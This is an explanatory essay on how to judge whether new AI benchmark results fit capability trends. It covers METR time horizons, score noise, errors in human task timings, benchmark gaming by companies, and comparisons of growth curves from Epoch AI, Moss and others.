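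A series of zero scores is compatible with almost any rate of progress. Benchmark designers also tend to keep the tasks that current models fail, so models that predate a benchmark are likely to score near its floor. By spring 2025, scores had started to rise. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.8% at a low-effort setting, and o3, about a year newer, scored 4%, a gain of 1.6 logits. Near the floor, even steady progress in ability multiplies the score. The increase was also more than two doublings, as some who trusted the trend pointed out, but for this reason that proves less than it seems to.

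The annual ARC Prize contest gives a cleaner comparison because entrants take the same kind of test each year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. That 67-point rise is 3.5 logits in a year, only slightly faster than the three logits a year in the table. A steady pace in logits could have produced both the long flat line and the surge.

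However, these were specialised contest entries, so their scores do not continue the GPT series. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A system can evidently do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2 without being capable of much else, which supports the sceptics' view that the benchmark measures a narrow skill. But failing a narrow test is poor evidence about general intelligence, so this also weakens the sceptics' argument from the zeros. The zeros correctly showed that the early GPT models were bad at these puzzles, but not how quickly that weakness would disappear.

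*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, which covers reasoning across many disciplines. The best score on the full set was then 8%, a little above the floor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. That is a gain of 3.5 logits in 22 months, or about one every six months. If the score had risen at a constant rate in logits, it would have been 33% at the halfway point. It would have gained 25 percentage points in the first eleven months and 41 in the next eleven, with no acceleration in ability.

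Two scores cannot show whether the pace was constant. Some of the gain may have come from the tools, in which case the models themselves improved more slowly than a logit every six months.

### When the trend holds only in some domains

A low score is much more informative if it comes from a kind of work that the trend didn't cover. According to the note for METR, time horizons in maths are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so visual computer use would be three to four years behind software at seven months per doubling. The note also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

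Suppose a forecaster takes Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks and uses it to predict the model's success on hour-long visual computer tasks. With a steepness of 0.6, the prediction is 80%. If the true horizon on those tasks is 40 to 100 times shorter, or three to seven and a half minutes, the model will score between 7% and 14%. The forecast would miss because it started from too long a horizon, but the forecaster might mistake the low score for a fluke or a sign that progress has stalled.

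Epoch AI made a similar point soon after METR published its original study in 2025. The best models then had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, so they should have completed about 95% of two-minute tasks of the same kind. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, but the best AI systems scored only a little over 40%. Models could also do some tasks far longer than their software horizons, such as quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read.

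A forecaster can go badly wrong by treating one domain as typical. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu that used a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time horizons. By that measure, AI systems of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. The progress in chess was real, but it was not a good reason to dismiss the same period's poor results in other fields.

Forecasters who trust the trend can reasonably reply that a late start in one field need not mean slower growth there, since horizons have also grown exponentially in fields other than software. But to support that claim, they need at least two comparable results from the field in question, not just the software trend.

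### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

Another reason to expect growth rates to differ between tasks is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, and AI companies have concentrated on such tasks. Choosing research directions is much harder to train for, because a new direction may take years to prove good or bad.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, but not on an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML also involves writing code, so the difference cannot simply be between programming and everything else. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits, and Epoch AI suggests that this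 may explain the steady pace.

The WeirdML result is weak evidence against acceleration because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With so little earlier data, a change in the trend would be hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a faster trend in software applies under different conditions.

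In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Counting only useful evaluation designs gives a score of zero, which puts the models at the floor, but METR's graded scale shows improvement over a year. METR had earlier rated models "clearly below the bar", whereas it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than the standard for designs its staff would actually use. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

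The time-horizon trend does not explain away these results, because it comes mostly from tasks that a program can score. The results matter most to people who expect AI research to speed itself up, since METR chose the tasks for their relevance to automating that research. If AI systems cannot tell a useful experiment from a useless one, people will still have to choose which experiments to run, and that could limit the feedback loop. Some speed-up is evidently still possible, since METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic comes from a time when models were still poor at designing evaluations.

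Companies' records of how staff use AI raise the same problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the best-known charts dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research.

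A gap of about five doublings is good evidence that the benchmark horizon does not describe everyday research work. By itself it doesn't show that the growth rate is wrong, because two quantities can double at the same pace and stay a factor of 33 apart. Naam's better argument against the trend is the finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may give the models messier work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

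### Checks before comparing a score with a trend

A new score and the trend it is compared with should measure the same ability. An overall index can hide large differences between abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its maths score of 170 was also a record, but its software score was 164, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster who expected a software record because of the overall trend would have been disappointed for no good reason.

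Benchmarks that share a name don't necessarily measure the same ability, either. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* distinguishes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which test passive reasoning, from ARC-AGI-3, where models have to explore unfamiliar environments and adapt. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 after a high one on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not a decline.

The scores being compared must also be on the same scale. An 80% time horizon should be compared with earlier 80% horizons, and a percentage score needs converting before its growth is compared with a straight-line trend in ability. Logits are usually better than percentages for this, but they are a convention. Other S-shaped formulas can fit benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently, so equal steps in logits may not be equal steps in ability. Time horizons have a similar problem between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found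 that doublings were easier to achieve.

Tools and effort can change a score more than a year of progress does. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI's staff, since the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the set-up. OpenAI enabled one setting that let the model keep its reasoning from move to move and another that condensed long histories. With OpenAI's set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up.

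OpenAI had an interest in that explanation, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from September 2026 for two set-ups. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning. Treated as success rates, these scores differ by about 3.7 logits, slightly more than the winning entries gained on ARC-AGI-2 in a year. Lowering the effort to medium on the standard set-up also cut the score to 38.6%.

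The standard set-up lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms, while the more generous one comes closer to showing what a model can do with good supporting software. Measuring a trend requires testing earlier and later models under the same conditions. A forecaster who switches to the more generous set-up only after a disappointing score will make progress look faster than it was.

Finally, the trend should predict a score well away from the test's floor and ceiling. In the first example, scores take only 16 months to rise from 12% to 88%. If the forecast is 50%, a model four months behind will score 27%, which is 23 fewer correct answers on a 100-question test. If the forecast is 1.8%, the same delay lowers the score by about one question, too few to distinguish from sampling error.

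A score of zero is still a serious miss when the forecast was 50%, but it doesn't show how large the miss is. The model might be five logits short or ten, and only an easier test could distinguish between them.

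## How noisy a benchmark result is

Even on a test of the right difficulty, a score depends partly on luck. With different questions of the same kind, the same model would have got a slightly different percentage right. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 50% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9 percentage points. On 500 questions it is 2 points. A 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, extends about two standard errors in each direction. The interval is 32% to 68% for 30 questions and 46% to 54% for 500.

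Nine points is a lot compared with the progress forecasters want to detect. With a steepness β of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a model that completes half of all tasks of a certain length will complete 65% of them once its horizon has doubled. A doubling therefore adds about 15 points, so 9 points correspond to 0.6 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, ordinary bad luck on 30 tasks can make a model that is exactly on trend look four months behind. With 500 tasks, equally bad luck would make it look one month behind.

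### Why repeated runs add so little

Running each task several times seems a cheap way to get more data, but the runs are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, either all passes or all failures. This happened in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data. If the runs had been independent, with the chances of success given by the fitted curves, it would have happened in about 60%. (Even that figure is high because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given model that identical results are likely anyway.)

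Suppose a model always solves ten of 30 tasks, never solves another ten, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the last ten on any run. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours looked roughly like this. With one run per task, the standard error is 9.1 points. With eight runs per task, treating all 240 results as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 points, but the correct figure is 7.7. Even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 7.5, because more runs make the score on these 30 tasks more precise but don't show how the model would have done on 30 others.

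### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from its own data. For each sample, METR draws task families, some several times and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and refits the success curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from many such samples. METR starts by drawing families because a model that can do one task in a family can usually do the others, so twenty similar tasks provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones. METR's weighting also accounts for this by counting a family of 16 tasks as much as four separate tasks.

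The table gives some of METR's intervals and shows how far each extends from the published estimate.

| Model | Task suite | 95% interval | Doublings below the estimate | Doublings above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | January 2026 | 1h14m to 3h21m | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 1h57m to 8h | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 1h49m to 20h25m | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 2h50m to 12h9m | 0.9 | 1.2 |
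| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Thomas Kwa, the original study's first author, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 on the limits of the method. As a rule of thumb, he said, the intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and further for the newest models. He had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, which is almost twice as long.

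The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed considerably when METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. But the interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, covers 3.6 doublings, slightly more than the original interval for Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 131 days, that is almost 16 months of progress. Cotra did not take the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, because the task suite was nearly saturated, had few very long tasks, and relied on guesses for how long many of those tasks take humans.

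### What moves a time horizon

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry examines the main sources of uncertainty in those results, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Barry considers task selection the largest source. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so the results at any given length depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common there.

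A few tasks can change a model's result a lot. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11h59m to 7h11m, or by 0.7 doublings. Almost all of the drop comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these five, and Opus 4.6 always did. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10% without the public tasks.

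The human times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Barry estimates that 80% of such figures are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three. Errors of this size create bias as well as noise, because the longest recorded times will tend to be too high. A model that completes those tasks therefore gets credit for longer tasks than it did.

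To estimate the bias, Barry added random error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a suite without errors. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, or 0.4 to 0.7 doublings. The correction is very uncertain, because adding roughly as much error as the data already contained could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%. Horizons for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If the correction is even roughly right, METR's suite overstated only the newest horizons, and some of the apparent acceleration was an artefact.

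The 50% horizon also depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%. To show the effect, Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The reasonable curves Barry tried for this model gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

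Most of Barry's alternatives lower the newest 50% horizons but leave them inside METR's intervals. A forecaster should therefore treat the published horizons for models near the end of the January suite as more likely to be too high than too low.

A model's measured horizon can change even when the same tasks are repeated. In its January update, METR reported re-testing five models on the original tasks after switching the software it uses to run them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Only GPT-4o's and o3's success rates differed by more than chance would explain, and both were higher with the old software. Sonnet 4.5's apparent gain of 0.4 doublings may therefore have been due to chance.

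### Two reanalyses

In a paper published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. They found this by relaxing METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, and used the same curve for all 26 models. In a second version, they added item response theory, which let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and let tasks in a family share part of that difference. Their baseline was a variant of METR's method in which all the models' success curves are equally steep. Barry had found that this variant predicted unseen results best.

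To test the new curves, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions beat the standard on all twelve measures of accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch and date from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to be careful with the early part of METR's chart, but it matters little for judging whether a model in late 2026 fell short of its forecast.

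Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability on these tasks well, even though part of its scale is marked with the wrong number of minutes. This is reassuring for anyone who counts misses in METR's published doublings, because those doublings still correspond to roughly equal gains in ability.

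Nobody knows whether the relation between task length and difficulty stays linear for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty rose unusually steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours, measured horizons would grow slowly there even while ability kept improving at the same pace, and several models in a row would get disappointing results. If difficulty barely rose over some range, horizons would jump without any faster improvement in ability.

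METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly. In a robustness check from November 2026, ErnestScribbler instead treated these times as uncertain, because there were few attempts, some people failed, and nobody completed some of the tasks. ErnestScribbler then carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend.

The doubling time hardly changed, and the confidence intervals on horizons widened by only 14%. Systematic errors matter much more. If the people METR timed were all slower than typical professionals by about as much as one professional differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, an error of 1.2 doublings. Accounting for failed attempts instead raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because when a person gives up after three hours, the task probably takes longer than that. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons that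 had little to do with the task's length.

### Why a trend can be better known than its points

If every human completion time in METR's suite were 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the whole line on the logarithmic chart would be 1.2 doublings too high. The line's slope, and therefore the doubling time, would not change. The slope would be wrong only if the errors differed between early and late models.

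Independent errors don't cancel, but they matter less over a long period. If two models are four doublings apart and each horizon has an independent error of half a doubling, the measured difference has an error of about 0.7 doublings, or 18% of the difference. If they are eight doublings apart, the same error is 9%. Using all the models in between reduces the uncertainty further.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more precise than its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon. The interval for GPT-5 runs from under two hours to eight, a factor of four, while the interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or about 20% either side of 131. Even the narrower interval allows between 2.3 and 3.4 doublings in a year, so two forecasters who both accept METR's data could differ by a factor of two about next year's horizon.

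Errors shared by all the models also partly cancel when a forecaster compares a new model with the trend. If METR happened to pick hard tasks, it will have underestimated both the new model and the older ones that determine the trend, so its estimate of the gap between them will be more accurate than its estimate of either. The published interval includes this shared error, so it is somewhat too wide for judging whether a model is behind the trend. Kwa says only that the errors in comparisons between models are "a bit smaller", and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

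Task errors cancel less when a model is near the upper limit of the suite. The long tasks that largely determine Opus 4.6's horizon had almost no influence on GPT-4's, because GPT-4 failed practically all of them. A mistake in those tasks therefore changes the new model's horizon but hardly affects the older models'. Errors also cancel less when a forecaster compares a score from a new suite with a trend from an old one. This is why the published horizons of two GPT-4 versions could fall by a third or more when METR changed its tasks, although the models were the same.

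### Whether the errors grow with task length

Witkin makes the strongest attack on the cancellation argument in *Against the METR graph*. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original study used about three successful attempts per task. METR paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most would have earned more by working slowly. Witkin also points out that METR's own engineers repaired its software much faster than the contractors did.

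If such problems inflated all the times by the same factor, they would not change the doubling time. Witkin argues that they inflated the times for long tasks more. An expert might finish a long task much faster than other people but can't save much time on a very short one, so experts' times would span a narrower range than the times METR recorded. The horizons would then have grown less than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be longer.

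In Kwa's note, METR replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much. Suppose the times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, of which 11 would be real. A measured doubling time of seven months would really be eight and a half months. Forecasts of distant milestones would change a lot, but the growth would still be exponential and fast.

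The reply works less well for recent growth. Kwa passes on a caveat from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR systematically misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. An increase from one hour to eight is only three doublings. If the estimates are right at one hour but double the true length at eight, only two of those doublings are real, and a measured doubling time of four months should be six.

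It isn't clear whether errors in the recorded times make growth look faster or slower than it was. Barry's analysis suggests that the longest recorded times are too long, which supports Witkin. But METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This does inflate the times, as Witkin argues, but it inflates short tasks proportionally more than long ones, which would make growth look slower.

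ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can check. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and correcting them would make the estimated growth faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

Witkin also points out that METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times, and expects intervals for those times to be enormous. This is only partly right, because ErnestScribbler's calculation shows that random errors in the times widen the intervals on horizons only slightly, as errors on different tasks partly average out. But a biased sample of people stays biased however many tasks they attempt, and no confidence interval can measure that bias.

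### Whether the tasks are representative

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores them, nobody else is involved, the environment rarely changes, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. The original study rated the tasks for "messiness". Witkin notes that no model tested at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. METR later found that models do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

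These findings are good reasons not to equate a two-hour horizon with two hours of an engineer's job. They are weaker evidence about the growth rate, which could be the same on messy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the same method to test whether the trend holds on other benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, horizons were at least 50 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were far shorter but growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

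In a comment under the article in Transformer, Witkin replied that these benchmarks share many of METR's faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, agreement among these benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones. But guessed times and unrealistic tasks would again undermine the growth trend only if the error they cause grew from one generation of models to the next. Training for the benchmarks could easily cause a growing error, because companies can do more of it every year.

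Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved" and that people should look for better information. One reader objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, so the useful question is how much it should change one's views, and asked for predictions that METR or others could test. The reader's approach is more practical for a forecaster, who needs some estimate of the growth rate and would otherwise rely on evidence with fewer published checks.

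### Whether companies can game the tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of that year, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of the topics, mostly security contests and machine-learning engineering. A company could train on similar tasks and gain a longer horizon from one or two extra successes, perhaps without intending to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how sensitive the figure was. The model completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the roughly six two-to-four-hour tasks, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes.

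shash42 also suspected that METR's logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. Using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed steepness, shash42 recovered much the same straight line on the logarithmic chart. In the comments, a METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend. Another commenter observed that a model which solves one more task stays on the trend only if it appears at the right time. Had models stopped improving for a year, their accuracy and their horizons would both have stayed flat, whatever curve METR used. The trend is a finding about the models, though shash42 is right that the horizon may contain little information beyond the accuracy.

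A related complaint was that human time predicts AI success only because the suite includes tasks of a few seconds. A commenter removed these tasks and found that, as tasks got longer, success fell at almost the same rate as before. But the fit was much looser, with R² falling from 0.83 to 0.51.

The suspicion about training is harder to dismiss. METR compared models' performance on public and private tasks, which would reveal whether a model had memorised the public ones, and found little sign of that. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no memorised material. But training on thousands of similar tasks would improve a model's performance on public and private tasks alike, so the comparison cannot detect such training.

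Kwa concedes much of this. Companies can train on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which he considers hard. If companies devote a growing share of their training to tasks that a program can score, METR's trend will be steeper than progress in AI generally. If they then turn to other kinds of work, a new model could fall below that trend while improving as fast as ever at everything else.

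## Which growth curves past results support

Even with sound measurements, a forecaster has to choose which curve to fit to them. Several curves can fit the same points closely and still predict very different horizons for next year. A close fit alone is a poor reason to choose a curve, because a curve with more adjustable parameters can fit the noise in addition to the trend.

One safeguard is to penalize a curve for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common scoring rule, bases the penalty on the amount of data. With 15 models, an extra parameter has to cut the mean squared error by about 17% to improve the score. A more direct test is to fit each curve to only the earlier models and see which one best predicts the later ones.

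METR originally chose an exponential because it fit models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much more closely than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But METR judged all three curves on the same models it had used to fit them.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

An S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential until it has nearly levelled off. The S-curve's height is E / (1 + E/L), where E is the exponential it follows at first and L is the S-curve's ceiling. It therefore lies log₂(1 + E/L) doublings below the exponential. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is 0.07 doublings. The gap reaches half a doubling only at 29% of the ceiling, when fewer than two doublings of growth remain.

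METR's confidence intervals extend at least 0.7 doublings in each direction, so a model with a five-hour time horizon would look much the same whether growth levelled off at 100 hours or at 10,000. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data. When only the early part of an S-curve is visible, tiny differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

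World population provides a famous example of a close fit that failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola in the journal *Science* that matched population estimates for the previous two thousand years. In billions, it was

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population would become infinite when t reached 2026.87, which they gave as Friday, 13 November 2026.

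| Year | Hyperbola, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. For forty years the curve stayed within about 13% of the actual population, so it would have passed most tests on later data. The error was visible much earlier in the growth rate. In 2000 the hyperbola implied growth of 3.7% a year, but the population was growing by about 1.3%, and the rate had been falling since the 1960s.

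A curve can also underestimate later growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits a different curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The curve fits those estimates well, but after 1700 the population grew much faster than the curve predicted.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures of capability: its own index, METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. It took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

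| Curve | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant doubling time |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning and other models | A constant doubling time for each group, possibly with a jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant doubling time that may change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Doubling time that shrinks very gradually |
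| Quadratic | Shrinking doubling time |
| Power law | Shrinking doubling time |
| Exponential | Doubly exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For time horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, then measured the curve's errors on the next model and on all models released within the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It then added one observation to the training data, refitted the curves and repeated the test. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their six-month errors. A curve that bends to follow noise usually does badly on this test, because it continues the bend into the future.

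Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on the three measures other than WeirdML. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months at that pace.

Epoch AI checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster. It repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-breaking models, and again with only the companies' main numbered releases. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

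Epoch AI's results are good evidence that progress has sped up since 2023, but much weaker evidence for one particular form of acceleration. Epoch AI removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would then fit best. On each measure, several other accelerating curves came close to the best one.

Epoch AI also doesn't attribute the whole change to reasoning. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but around the same few months, companies also started using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them.

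The winning curve also relies on hindsight. In June 2024, the first cut-off for Epoch AI's own index, nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September. The line with one bend is closer to what a forecaster could have used at the time, because the bend is estimated from the data, but it did not win overall.

None of the eight curves levels off. The second of two lines can be flatter than the first, but Epoch AI did not test an S-curve, so forecasters cannot use its study to judge whether a ceiling is near.

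### Four shapes that fit METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did include a curve with a ceiling. Moss used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR fits the trend afterwards. Moss tried four shapes for how ability grows: a straight line (which again means an exponential horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve.

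All four curves fit past results about equally well and nearly match over that period, but they diverge afterwards. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicts an observation left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. This tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data, which is easier than predicting how the next year's models will perform.

| Growth of ability | Date of one-month horizon (95% interval) | Date of 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
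|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve is missing from the table because it almost always levels off before reaching one month. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so the choice of curve matters far more than the intervals suggest. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the curve is correct, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

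Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible dates and updates it using the data, but METR's data left the range practically unchanged. A singularity date taken from such a fit therefore mostly reflects the dates assumed at the start. The data were a little more informative about the power law, which can describe growth slower or faster than exponential, and they favoured faster growth. This counts against a gradual slowdown that follows a power law, but not against an S-curve.

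A METR researcher replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four shapes would probably fit those early models badly. The researcher expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the scores differed by only about three points. But the combined data had a kink around the start of the newer data, which no single smooth curve follows well. Moss had not fitted a line with a bend, but thought a line that bends around the time of o1 looked better than a straight one, which agrees with Epoch AI's result.

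The two sides also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR's estimates are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length and pull the average success rate down. For the newest model in the data, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while Moss calculated about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random.

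METR's researcher answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already reflects much of their variation. Moss conceded that METR was not measuring performance on average tasks, but doubted that its curve fully captured the variation. A statistician who works with METR agreed that randomly picked tasks were the right standard, but used a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty. If so, the five-minute figure is too low.

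The dispute is about the line's height, not its slope. With random tasks instead of average ones, the exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon 20 months later, in October 2030 rather than February 2029. For the two accelerating curves, the delay is 10 to 14 months at either threshold.

### An S-curve that had already passed its midpoint

The strongest statistical case for a slowdown is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026), which fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ge and colleagues put the curve's inflection, the point at which it stops getting steeper, on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but put its inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues offered their result to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast, and they accept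 that exponential growth may continue.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. As they acknowledge, the comparison is unfair to METR's curve because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

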